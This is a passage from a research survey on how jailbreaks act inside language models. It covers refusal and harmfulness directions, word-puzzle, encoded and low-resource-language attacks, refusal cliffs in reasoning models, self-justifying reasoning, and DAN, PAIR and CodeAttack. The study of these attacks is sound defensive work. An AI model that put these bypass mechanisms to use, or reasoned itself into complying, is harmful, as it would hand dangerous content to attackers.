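A low harmfulness reading supports this diagnosis only if the model understood the request. A model that can't decode a cipher won't detect the harm in it, but it can't give the attacker a useful answer either. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, gave unclear answers to requests in Base64. Studies of disguised requests often count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, so they can mistake a failure to understand the request for a jailbreak.

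### A word puzzle in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread) contains the most detailed trace of a disguised request. It covers one prompt, which hides the word "bomb" in a word puzzle and asks how to make one. Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the word, gives a sentence of general information about making a bomb, and then stops to say that it can't provide detailed instructions.

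The researchers used transcoders, as Swain and Dutta did, to build attribution graphs, which show the features that contributed to a particular output token and the links between them. The graphs don't explain why the model attends to one token rather than another, and this gap affects part of the result.

They first traced a refusal of the plain question. The word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons, which combine with "make" to activate features for making a bomb. Those activate features for dangerous weapon requests, which combine with features for a dialogue between a user and an assistant to activate a cluster for harmful requests and refusals. That cluster makes the model more likely to start its answer with "I", the usual first word of Claude's refusals.

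In the puzzle version, the model's first word is "BOMB", but the attribution graph shows that it never combined the letters into the concept of a bomb before writing it. Instead, several groups of features each pick out a letter from the puzzle and make outputs containing that letter more likely, and "BOMB" is the output they jointly favour. The model also had about a 10% chance of misspelling the ending, which would be odd if it had represented the whole word in advance.

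At the start of the assistant's turn, two features related to harmful requests or refusals were only about 2% as active as they were on the plain question. A third, less specific feature was 30% as active. These are feature activations rather than projections onto the harmfulness and refusal directions, but they come from the part of the prompt where researchers usually measure refusal. They are consistent with mismatched generalization, which predicts low readings on both directions.

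The model didn't refuse even after writing "BOMB". It produced the next few words mainly by copying and following grammar, and the two most relevant harm or refusal features reached only about 30% and 10% of the peak they reached when the question was asked plainly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model had represented a bomb and a question about how to make something, but hadn't combined them. The features for making a bomb became active only after the model had written "To make a bomb" in its answer.

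To test this, the researchers activated one of those features on the word "BOMB", at ten times the level it reached later in the answer. This activated the features for harmful requests and could make the model refuse immediately. Features that respond to "bomb" in more general contexts never raised the probability of refusal above 6% at any strength. The difference supports the researchers' explanation, although ten times the natural level is a strong intervention.

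By the end of the phrase "To make a bomb", the features for making a bomb had reached about 80% of their level on the plain question, but the model had already started to answer. Lindsey and colleagues describe a competition between refusing and finishing the explanation. At that point, the probability of switching to a refusal was about 5%. A word or two later, about 30% of completions still avoided the substance with a vague phrase. Once the model had named a first ingredient, it was very likely to keep listing ingredients until the sentence or clause ended.

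The model refused at the start of the next sentence, where features for harmful requests combined with features for new sentences to promote the word "However". When the researchers switched off the new-sentence features and kept the attention patterns fixed, the model mostly refused directly, without "However". When they switched off the same features but let the attention patterns change, it kept complying. New sentences therefore seem to matter mainly through attention, which the graphs don't trace. The attack also worked somewhat better when the answer had no sentence breaks, as this explanation predicts.

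Both proposed causes thus appear in a single answer, one after the other. Lindsey and colleagues treat the puzzle as an obfuscated input that safety training doesn't cover. They compare the model's difficulty in stopping to the effect of a prefilled answer, except that here the model wrote the prefix itself.

The diagnosis doesn't quite fit the first stage, because it applies to requests the model has understood. Claude 3.5 Haiku started to answer before it had pieced the request together, so it could not yet recognise the request as harmful. Adding puzzles to the safety data might not fix this unless the training also led the model to work out the hidden word before answering. The second stage may also involve less competition than the description suggests, since Kwon found that base models with no safety training depend on the opening of an answer about as much as chat models do.

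The trace covers one prompt on one model, and the attack only partly worked. With small changes to the puzzle, the model was very likely to refuse soon after writing the hidden word. Lindsey and colleagues warn that other jailbreaks probably work differently.

### Harm probes on encoded requests

Encodings such as Base64 are closer to Wei and colleagues' original example, but there is much less evidence about how models process them internally. In an appendix, Kwon applied the harm probe from the prefilling study to requests altered with techniques from a published taxonomy of prompt injection. The probe's score stayed high when role-play or a change of tense disguised the request, but fell sharply for Base64, Morse code and reversed text, which the models couldn't decode.

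These low scores reflect a lack of capability, so they aren't evidence of mismatched generalization. Kwon predicted in advance that this blind spot would shrink steadily as models got larger. A comparison of three sizes refuted the prediction, and the results for individual techniques weren't comparable across models, so Kwon presents the work as exploratory. If the blind spot persists in larger models, they may still be unable to decode the text, or they may decode it without detecting the harm. Giving each model harmless questions in the same encodings would help distinguish these explanations.

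*Trojan-Speak* (2026), a study of attacks on content classifiers, tested a harm probe trained on ordinary text. The probe did no better than chance on encoded text that the model couldn't decode (AUC 0.27 to 0.46). After fine-tuning taught the model to decode the text, the probe's AUC rose to between 0.97 and 0.99. The harm signal therefore appeared once the model could read the text, contrary to what mismatched generalization predicts.

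This result may not carry over directly to Base64, for two reasons. A model that learns an encoding through fine-tuning may connect it to ordinary text more closely than one that picks it up from scattered examples in pretraining. The probe also used activations from every layer, so it shows that the information was somewhere in the model, but not that it was available where the model decides whether to refuse.

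A probe's accuracy also depends on which tokens it reads. Kwon warns that attacks that change the prompt can degrade a probe that reads it, and cites Doda's *Before the Last Token* (2026), on how safety probes that read only the final token fail. If a signal is present earlier in the prompt but missing at the end, such a probe would give a low score to a request even though the model had represented its harm.

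*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) found that the structure of a disguise can matter more than its wording. It studied diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions across the whole answer instead of writing from left to right. A classifier that reads the prompt's representations was good at detecting both plain harmful requests and requests rewritten by PAIR. It missed more requests when the attack nested them in a benign-looking context or mixed the text with masked positions. Kwon's results and the Claude trace fit this finding. Role-play and changes of tense left the harm signal in place, while the puzzle broke the request into parts that the model didn't combine in time.

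### The refusal direction in fourteen languages

Translation allows a larger test, because it preserves a request's meaning and models can answer in many languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated Arditi and colleagues' English prompts into 13 other languages. They gave models 572 harmful prompts in each language, translated the answers back into English, and used WildGuard to classify each one as a refusal or not.

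They found that the languages largely share a refusal mechanism. In models from four families, ablating the English refusal direction greatly increased compliance in every language. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, and ablating any one of them typically raised compliance to around 90% or more. Adding a direction from English, German or Thai reduced compliance to nearly zero in most languages. So when a translated request succeeds, the reason isn't that the model lacks a refusal direction that works in that language.

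Wang and colleagues argue instead that models don't separate harmful requests from harmless ones as clearly outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score. For each prompt, a is the average distance from its activation to the others in its own group, and b is the average distance to the other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. If a is 2 and b is 3, the score is 1/3. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts each model complied with, followed by the average silhouette score.

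| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 / 0.50 | 9.6 / 0.39 | 0.4 / 0.31 |
| German | 3.5 / 0.22 | 13.5 / 0.24 | 1.4 / 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9 / 0.23 | 14.9 / 0.20 | 3.1 / 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0 / 0.24 | 21.0 / 0.21 | 4.5 / 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 / 0.32 | 74.0 / 0.29 | 56.6 / 0.23 |

English has the highest score and the lowest compliance in all three models, and in Gemma all five languages fit the explanation's prediction that lower scores go with higher compliance. In Llama and Qwen, however, Yoruba has the second-highest score and by far the highest compliance. German has the lowest score in Llama, yet the model rarely complies with requests in German.

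Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's scores to harmful prompts that form a compact group but aren't well separated from the harmless ones. This is possible because the score depends only on the ratio of the two distances. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.75, the score is again 1/3, although the groups are a quarter as far apart as in the first example. A refusal probably depends on how far an activation extends along the refusal direction, so the silhouette score may be the wrong measure.

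They also measured separation at the layer and token where they had extracted the refusal direction. Citing Zhao and colleagues, they describe their analysis as downstream of the point where the model detects harm. Poor separation there could mean that the model didn't detect the harm, or that it did but the signal never reached the refusal direction.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language (one with little text and few tools for training models) in that study. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the tests on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests before any intervention, after ablating the English refusal direction, and after adding it.

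| Language | Silhouette score | Compliance | English direction ablated | English direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 4.9% | 99.8% | – |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7% | 99.8% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9% | 97.7% | 41% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0% | 99.1% | 43% |

Compliance and separation match better here than in the earlier study. Yoruba also fits this pattern, with a separation score of 0.085 and 61.5% compliance. Belarusian requests get much the same responses as English ones once the refusal direction is added or removed, but adding it prevents only about half of the compliance in Bashkir and Tajik.

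Adding the refusal direction should bypass the recognition step, so it might be expected to restore refusals in every language if the model's only problem were failing to recognise the harm. One explanation for the partial effect is that the requests start with different refusal readings. Suppose the model refuses when the reading exceeds 3, and the intervention adds 2. A Belarusian request that starts at 2 ends at 4 and is refused, but a Bashkir request that starts at 0.5 reaches only 2.5. Another explanation is that the direction produces refusals less effectively in a language that safety training hardly covered. Ivanova's results don't distinguish between the two.

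Directions from Bashkir and Tajik were much weaker. Ablating the Bashkir direction left the model complying with 6% of English requests, about the same as before. Ablating the Tajik direction raised this to 33%, compared with 93% for the Belarusian direction. We would expect weak directions from languages in which the model answers most harmful requests, because the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests would then contain little related to refusal. Bashkir's refusal signal also resembled the English one most closely in layers 35 to 40, but Ivanova took the directions from layer 30.

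The study covers one model and uses machine translation. Ivanova relied on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, rather than of the three target languages, to check the translations, and was least confident about Bashkir. A poor translation could lose some of a request's harmful meaning, in which case a weak signal would be due to the translation rather than the model's safety training.

### Weak recognition or weak refusal

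Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, tried to separate the two kinds of failure directly. They paired 385 harmful AdvBench requests with harmless versions of similar structure and length, then translated both into languages from four tiers, ranked by how much training data exists. The top tier includes English, Chinese and German, the second Arabic and Korean, the third Turkish, Hindi and Swahili, and the lowest Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese. They also varied the prompts by mixing languages, changing the script or translating back and forth. The benchmark has 55,440 prompts in 18 languages.

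They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and the multilingual model Aya-Expanse-8B. With plain translation, Llama failed to refuse about 8% of harmful requests in the top tier of languages and over 70% in the lower two. It failed to refuse 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba. The next table covers all four kinds of prompt and gives the share of language and prompt-type combinations in which the model mostly refused.

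| Model | Top tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 75% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 88% | 50% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 75% | 75% | 31% |

All three models refused much less often from the third tier on. Ifebi and colleagues report conflicting figures for Aya in the lowest tier. They say it mostly complied in 95% of the combinations, but also that it failed to refuse only about 35% of plainly translated requests on average.

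To look for the cause, they trained a probe in each language to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. In the top three tiers, the probes reached an AUC of at least 0.85 from the early layers on. The Yoruba and Zulu probes fell close to chance in the late layers. The researchers conclude that the model recognizes harm only weakly in the lowest-resource languages, because the harm signal degrades. In the third tier, the model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless requests, but the refusal reading doesn't get high enough to trigger a refusal. They call this subthreshold activation.

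When they classified the failures layer by layer, most were mixed, with both the harm signal and the refusal signal weakened. A few in the lowest tier were failures of recognition alone. They found no case where a strong harm signal reached the refusal mechanism and the mechanism was then suppressed. Their results suggest that weak recognition plays a larger part in low-resource failures as training data gets scarcer.

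The probe results are less conclusive than they may seem. Ifebi and colleagues probed the model at the last template marker, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mostly reflect refusal. Each harmless prompt also had benign words in place of the harmful ones, so a probe could do well by detecting the harmful words even if the model didn't treat them as harmful. The separation and probe accuracy measurements cover only plain translation, so the explanations for mixed languages and changed scripts remain largely untested.

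Ifebi and colleagues compared the harm signal at the last instruction token with the refusal signal at the markers across languages. The correlation was positive in Qwen (0.53) but negative in Llama (−0.68) and Aya (−0.79). If low-resource languages simply lacked enough harm signal to trigger refusal, the correlation should be positive in all three models. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and leave activation patching for future work.

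Ifebi and colleagues found that the angle between a language's harmfulness subspace and the English one was 40 to 65 degrees even in the top tier, and 85 to 90 degrees in the lowest. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that refusal directions are roughly parallel across languages, because Ifebi and colleagues built their subspaces from probe weights. A probe's weights depend on how activations vary within each group as well as on the difference between the groups' averages, so two languages can have parallel average differences but probes that point in quite different directions.

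As with role-play, the third-tier results show a harm signal with too little refusal. But translation adds no persona or other goal that could compete with safety, so these results favour a version of mismatched generalization in which the model learned to recognise harm across languages but to refuse harmful requests mainly in the better-resourced ones.

The lowest tier looks closer to the original prediction of two low readings, but only if the models understood the requests. Ifebi and colleagues counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. Their coherence check covered an answer's language, characters and length, but not whether it addressed the request. A model that misread a Zulu prompt and wrote a paragraph about something else would count as jailbroken. The benchmark includes harmless prompts in every language, so researchers could check how often the models answer those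 correctly and compare harmfulness readings only for languages the models understand.

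## Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer. In an ordinary chat model, the post-instruction tokens come just before the answer, so researchers who take a refusal reading there are measuring the model right before it refuses or starts to help. In a reasoning model, those tokens come before the chain of thought, and another marker separates the chain of thought from the answer. Researchers can therefore also take readings at any point in the reasoning and at that marker.

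The activations at the request's tokens stay the same while the model reasons, as they do when an answer is prefilled. But the reasoning adds new text about the request, and later tokens can attend to that text. It might repeat that the request is harmful, or give reasons to help. A high refusal reading just after the request may therefore not reliably predict an answer that comes hundreds of tokens later.

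### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, tracked a refusal signal through the whole chain of thought in ten models. Five of them, including QwQ, Qwen3-Thinking and Phi-4-Reasoning, learned to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The other five were distilled, meaning they learned to imitate the reasoning of a stronger model, in most cases DeepSeek-R1.

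The researchers trained a probe on last-layer activations from 256 examples to predict whether the model would refuse. The probe was over 95% accurate on held-out examples. They then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning, and called its output the refusal score.

In the models that did badly on safety tests, the score rose, levelled off during the reasoning, and then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens, where the template closes the chain of thought. Before the drop, the score was about as high as in better-aligned models from the same family. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking had little or no drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and forced an answer, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often. Attackers can make refusal less likely by getting a model to reason for longer.

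To find what lowers the score, the researchers ran the probe separately on each attention head's output at the drop. A small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, pushed towards compliance. Switching off 3% of the heads cut the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. Llama Guard 4 measured this rate by judging whether each answer was harmful, so it would count a garbled answer as safe. Yin, Leong and colleagues acknowledge that removing many heads can make the output collapse.

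They also used the drop to choose training data. From 40,000 safety examples, they picked the 700 with the largest drops and fine-tuned two distilled models on those alone. Harmful answers on JailbreakBench fell from 32.0% to 5.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the 7-billion-parameter model. Training on all 40,000 examples lowered the rates to 2.5% and 1.0%. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by one point or less with the 700 examples.

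The probe's refusals came from AdvBench and its normal answers from a set of everyday conversations, so it could be detecting harmfulness, refusal or both. If it mostly detects harmfulness during the reasoning, the level stretch shows that the model still represents the request as harmful, but not that it intends to refuse. Like low refusal transfer in the role-play study, the drop may also partly reflect that the model is about to comply.

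### Harm throughout, refusal at the answer

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measured the two signals separately in six reasoning models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. For harmfulness they trained probes on what each attention block and each MLP adds to the residual stream. For refusal they used the model's own vocabulary. They converted the residual stream at a given layer into a score z for every possible next word, and compared words typical of refusals with words typical of compliance:

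R = log Σ exp(z_refusal words) − log Σ exp(z_compliance words)

The amount of refusal a component writes is how much its output changes R. Suppose there is one word of each kind, with scores of 2 and 5, so R is 2 − 5 = −3. If an MLP changes the scores to 4 and 3 on a harmful prompt, R rises to 1, so the MLP has written 4 units of refusal. If it writes only 0.5 on harmless prompts, the other 3.5 units depend on harm.

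The harm probes did better than chance at every sampled position. They were weakest in the middle of the reasoning and recovered at the start of the answer. The MLPs added little refusal signal a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the reasoning. At the start of the answer, the harm-dependent part of that signal, summed over the layers, jumped to a median of 16.76. It was 13.94 at the same point with reasoning switched off, so the reasoning doesn't seem to have built it up gradually.

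The refusal signal is weak midway through reasoning partly because of how it is measured. A model halfway through a sentence of reasoning is unlikely to predict an apology as its next word, even if the reasoning will end in a refusal. The measure can show when the model is about to refuse, but it would miss a plan to refuse later.

Together, the two studies suggest a simpler account of the cliff. Harmfulness stays readable while the model reasons, but the poorly aligned models fail to turn it into a refusal when the answer starts. This is a conjecture, because the models Weng and colleagues tested come from a family in which the cliff was small or absent, and nobody has applied both methods to the same model.

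Weng and colleagues also compared 18 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse. Harmfulness could already be read from the models' internals before post-training, which didn't systematically make it easier to read. In all 18 models, the MLPs wrote a stronger refusal signal after post-training. Reblitz-Richardson studied only one model, so this is broader evidence that models learn to recognize harm during pretraining. It also makes a high harmfulness reading unsurprising on inputs that safety training never covered.

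### Where the outcome is settled

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) argue in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that a reasoning model's answer is mostly decided before the reasoning starts. If so, the chain of thought adds little to the account already given for chat models. They studied Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, and labelled each final answer by a vote of four classifiers.

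A probe on the model's activations at the first token of the chain of thought predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. A probe given only the text of that token did little better than guessing. With harmful and harmless prompts pooled, the AUC was 0.90 to 0.97, but a probe can reach part of that score by detecting harm.

They also cut each chain of thought at various points and sampled eight answers from each cut. If a share q of the eight are refusals, the spread is

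V = 4q(1 − q)

which is 0 when all eight agree, 0.44 when seven do, and 1 when they split evenly. After only 20% of the reasoning, the average was below 0.2 in every model. Reasoning also changed few outcomes overall. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same majority outcome with reasoning on or off. Where the outcome changed, GPT-OSS tended to refuse more of everything and the other three tended to comply more.

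Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-8B and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 1,946 prompts, including many borderline cases. For each prompt they sampled five chains of thought and five answers from each. Answers that followed the same chain of thought varied much less than answers to the same prompt overall. If a model given the same prompt always refuses after one chain of thought and always complies after another, the reasoning has determined the outcome.

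Ri and colleagues found that the outcome rarely changes once the opening of the reasoning is fixed, and Yamaguchi and colleagues found that different reasoning can lead to different outcomes. Both findings would hold if chance in the first few sentences decides a borderline case and the rest follows from them. In the distilled Llama model, the first sentence alone often seemed to settle such cases. For one request about identity theft, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning gave average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same openings had broadly similar effects on the distilled Qwen model, which learned from the same teacher.

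In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome of borderline prompts settled more gradually. OpenAI trained that model to reason over its safety policies, while the distilled models were trained only to imitate a teacher's reasoning. This difference may explain the contrast, though the models also differ in size.

Ri and colleagues tested several methods of training reasoning models to be safer and found that these mostly pushed the models towards over-refusal. The 700-example repair could have had the same effect, since a low rate of harmful answers and an intact MMLU-Pro score don't rule it out. The repair would be good evidence of a gap in safety training, rather than a conflict between goals, only if the repaired models still answered harmless requests that sound alarming.

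### Refusal in the written reasoning

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all four reasoning models they tested, but less reliably than in chat models. It also harmed the models' other abilities more, typically reducing a model's score on reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30%.

One reason may be that the refusal also depends on the written reasoning. *Beyond a Single Direction* tested this in the distilled Llama model by steering its activations away from refusal.

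| What happened to the chain of thought | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|
| Kept as the model originally wrote it | 39% |
| Removed | 70% |
| Written again under steering | 94% |

The original reasoning therefore protected the refusal. The reasoning the model wrote under steering also preserved 48% of the steering's effect after it stopped, so text alone can move a model towards compliance. An ablation that leaves the reasoning in place tests only part of what the refusal depends on in this model.

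Reblitz-Richardson found that prefilled reasoning could change GPT-OSS-20B's decisions in both directions. When the reasoning argued that a harmless request was a violation, the model refused in 7 of 7 cases. When it excused a harmful request, the model complied in 6 of 10 cases, and in 5 of 10 when the test was repeated. The reading along the refusal direction also moved, but readings along random directions moved as far about one time in five, so this shift is weak evidence. The samples are tiny, and reasoning supplied by an experimenter may have effects that the model's own reasoning rarely has.

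In all of these experiments, the perceived harmfulness of the request could have stayed constant while the refusal changed. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) describe a case where both change. They studied models that, after further reasoning training on harmless material, sometimes produced reasoning that led them to answer harmful requests. They measured activations at the end of each sentence of reasoning, along one direction for perceived harmfulness and another for compliance. In sentences where the model produced a justification, such as an innocent purpose for the request, perceived harmfulness fell and compliance rose.

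These readings resemble those of persuasive jailbreaks in which the harmfulness score turns negative, except that here the model wrote the persuasion itself. Neither of the two causes obviously explains either case. Yong and Bach ran their causal comparison on 102 instances they had hand-labeled as showing this effect, so the comparison can't show how common the effect is.

The result also makes "the harmfulness reading" ambiguous for a reasoning model, because the reading at the request stays the same while the reading at the end of the reasoning can be much lower. Researchers who take only the first reading could wrongly report that the model still recognised the harm when it answered.

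### Role-play with reasoning, and in a larger model

Chowdhury and colleagues repeated part of their role-play study on Qwen3-14B with reasoning switched on. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer and the harmfulness retention at the request.

| Benchmark | Reasoning | Harmful answers, plain | Harmful answers, role-play | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Off | 0.0 | 97.4 | 0.751 |
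| AdvBench | On | 0.4 | 91.1 | 0.751 |
| HarmBench | Off | 25.0 | 87.5 | 0.883 |
| HarmBench | On | 29.5 | 87.9 | 0.864 |

Reasoning barely protected the model. As before, the difference between harmful and benign requests was better preserved at the request than at the start of the assistant's turn. But a reasoning model starts its turn with the chain of thought, so the second measurement comes before any reasoning. It can't show whether the difference came back during the reasoning, or whether the model lost it again just before the answer. Measuring at the marker that closes the reasoning would show this.

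They also tested Llama-3.1-70B, which doesn't write a chain of thought, on 520 AdvBench requests with a single role-play frame. Harmful answers rose from 2.5% to 34.2%, and the model still refused 64.8% of the requests. The 8-billion-parameter version had refused far fewer under every frame. When the larger model switched from refusing to answering harmfully, retention was 0.741 and refusal transfer was 0.067, compared with 0.784 and 0.174 when it kept refusing. The frame succeeded less often on the larger model, but when it did succeed, retention and refusal transfer were similar to those in the smaller model.

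### Open models and closed ones

None of these studies examined the internals of a closed reasoning model. Yamaguchi and colleagues list this among their limitations and warn that findings from distilled models may not transfer to models trained differently. GPT-OSS-20B is probably the open model most similar to a leading commercial system, since OpenAI trained it with techniques related to those it used for o3. It is also one of the models whose refusals depended on the reasoning differently from those of the distilled models.

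The strongest current systems have private weights, so outsiders can test only their behaviour, as Zhang and colleagues did when they inserted turn markers into Claude Sonnet 4's answers. Anthropic measured harm and refusal features inside a closed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but its trace covers only one prompt, which the model answered without reasoning first. The developer of a leading reasoning model could use the methods described here to measure whether the model still represents a request as harmful when it starts to comply.

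## Whether successful jailbreaks share a mechanism

Most of the readings so far come from studies of one type of attack, each with its own models, prompts and directions, so when two studies disagree, the cause could be the attacks or the methods. A few studies compare attacks more fairly by running several on the same model and measuring them in the same way. These studies disagree about how much successful jailbreaks have in common. The answer matters to developers because a defence against known attacks will work on new ones only if both depend on something the defence changes.

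### A persona, a rewrite and a coding task

*HARC* compares successful DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack prompts on Llama-3.1-8B. CodeAttack hides a harmful request inside a programming task. The readings were taken at layer 27 of 32, where the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly orthogonal. The table shows the readings before the model started its answer and while it was writing.

| Prompt | Harmfulness, before | Refusal, before | Harmfulness, during | Refusal, during |
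|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High | High |
| DAN | High | Low | High | High |
| PAIR | Negative | High | High | High |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low | Moderate | Weak or negative |
| Harmless request | Low | Low | Low | Low |

DAN produces the readings expected from competing objectives, and CodeAttack produces the low harmfulness and refusal readings expected from mismatched generalization. PAIR fits neither pattern, because the model complies even though its refusal reading is high.

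The PAIR result also conflicts with the paper's list of contributions, which says that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model processes the prompt. The abstract, which says that attacks suppress either direction, is more accurate. Chua and colleagues say the attacks succeed by committing the model to complying before a refusal signal can appear, but with PAIR the signal was there before the answer began. Either a reading at a late layer misses what triggers a refusal, or something else outweighed the signal.

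PAIR's harmfulness score was negative at nearly every layer, most strongly in the first few and the last few. The first few layers have done little to combine words into a meaning, so a strong effect there suggests that the score partly reflects wording. Chua and colleagues similarly suggest that PAIR's rewrites resemble educational or safety-minded text. CodeAttack's harmfulness score stayed near zero at every layer.

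The results for Qwen-2.5-7B are less clear. CodeAttack prompts again looked like harmless requests before the answer, but the paper's descriptions of PAIR conflict. One passage reports that PAIR prompts had moderate to high readings on both directions in this model, while another reports that PAIR made the harmfulness reading negative in both models.

### Registering harm while writing it

To take readings during the answer, the researchers averaged activations over its first 32 tokens and built two new directions:

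harmfulness = average(harmful answers) − average(harmless answers)

refusal = average(refusals) − average(harmful answers)

The harmful answers came from the model with its refusal direction ablated, because it normally refuses harmful requests. Using harmful answers in both formulas is meant to separate the content of an answer from the act of refusing.

While the model was answering DAN and PAIR prompts, its readings were close to those for plain harmful requests. With PAIR, the model had missed the harm in the request but detected it in its own answer. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises the harm in what it is writing, but that this recognition doesn't lead to a refusal. Like results from probes on a partly written answer, these readings don't show that the model understood the request before it began answering.

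The high refusal reading during the answer is harder to interpret. The refusal direction points away from harmful answers, so a complying answer should have a lower reading than a refusal. But in Llama, the harmfulness and refusal directions for answers overlap slightly (cosine similarity 0.27), so harmful content alone raises the refusal reading a little. The readings are also peak values, so a high one doesn't necessarily mean the model was close to refusing.

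CodeAttack's answers had weaker readings, perhaps because the model only partly registered the harm or because directions built from ordinary prose don't work well on code. The paper is also inconsistent about this attack. Its main analysis separates CodeAttack's answers from harmless ones, but a later section groups them together.

The unmodified models' behaviour gives some support to the idea that mismatched generalization explains CodeAttack. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt predicted that mismatched generalization could get worse with scale, and CodeAttack drew more harmful responses on average from the larger model in each family. Its average harmfulness score, assigned by a language model on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.35 in the smaller model to 0.69 in the larger one in Llama, and from 0.42 to 0.63 in Qwen. PAIR's score rose in Llama but fell in Qwen.

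### Vectors that counter other jailbreaks

The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery collected 25 types of jailbreak, most from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's collection, and applied them to 352 harmful requests. They tested Qwen1.5 14B, MPT 7B and two Vicuna models, and kept the 12 to 14 types that worked best on each. They excluded Base64 and similar encodings.

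For each type, they built a jailbreak vector at a middle layer:

v = average(requests with the jailbreak) − average(the same requests without it)

Vectors from different jailbreak types mostly had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. The researchers then subtracted each vector from the model's activations on 20 successful examples of every type. Whichever vector they subtracted, at most 14% of the jailbreaks still worked on average, and at most 0.5% did in Qwen. When they subtracted a random vector of the same length, 57% to 71% still worked, and some of the drop came from garbled answers.

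The vector from optimized suffixes stopped every jailbreak in the three models where the researchers could test it, although the suffixes were gibberish and most of the other attacks were readable text. A vector from a jailbreak that exploits competing objectives could also stop one that exploits mismatched generalization, the other proposed cause. Adding the vectors to plain harmful requests led the models to give harmful answers to between 27% and 93% of them, compared with at most 19% for a random vector.

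This is strong evidence that the jailbreaks have a common effect, but weaker evidence that they have a common cause. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal reading is above 3, and a plain harmful request gives a reading of 5. One attack hides the harm and lowers the reading to 1, and another draws attention away from the request and lowers it to 2. Their vectors therefore have components of −4 and −3 along the refusal direction. Subtracting either vector raises the reading above 3 for both attacks, so the model refuses both requests even though the attacks work in different ways.

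The vectors come from the tag that closes the user's turn, where refusal is usually measured, so they probably include a large drop in refusal. Subtracting one would then be much like adding the refusal direction, which makes models refuse harmless requests too. The test used only successful jailbreaks, so it can't rule this out.

Ball and colleagues proposed that successful jailbreaks might all work by making the model perceive requests as less harmful. In most of the models, jailbreaks lowered the reading on their harmfulness vector, most strongly in Vicuna 13B and much less in MPT 7B. But the size of the drop didn't predict success. Hiding the request among poetry tasks lowered the reading more than almost any other method, yet it worked on only 33% of requests in Vicuna 13B. A persona jailbreak lowered the reading much less in Qwen but worked on 97% of requests.

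For jailbreaks that leave harmfulness fairly high, they suggest the same two explanations that fit role-play, a competing goal or a failure to turn recognised harm into a refusal. They attribute that failure to mismatched generalization.

### Probes that fail on new attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested 35 attacks with 300 harmful requests on five open models with three to eight billion parameters. The median attack succeeded 2% to 26% of the time, depending on the model, although one persona attack worked over 90% of the time on Ministral 8B.

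The researchers trained probes to predict from the prompt's final token whether a jailbreak attempt would succeed. Half the examples in each dataset were successes, so guessing would be 50% accurate. On new examples of attacks seen in training, the probes were over 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. The researchers then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested them on the tenth, leaving out each attack in turn. Average accuracy on the left-out attacks was typically below 70%, and the probes often did worse than guessing. The exception was Ministral, which the researchers describe as lacking safety fine-tuning.

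They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. But a probe can also predict success accurately by recognising which attack was used. Suppose the training data has 100 attempts with each of two attacks, and one succeeded 90 times and the other 10 times. A probe that predicts success for the first attack and failure for the second is right 180 times out of 200, without detecting anything about how either attack works. On a third attack, its predictions would depend on which of the two the new prompt resembles, and they could easily be worse than chance.

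Applying every attack to the same 300 requests shows whether the request or the attack matters more, but it doesn't remove this shortcut. Training on equal numbers of successes and failures from each attack would remove it.

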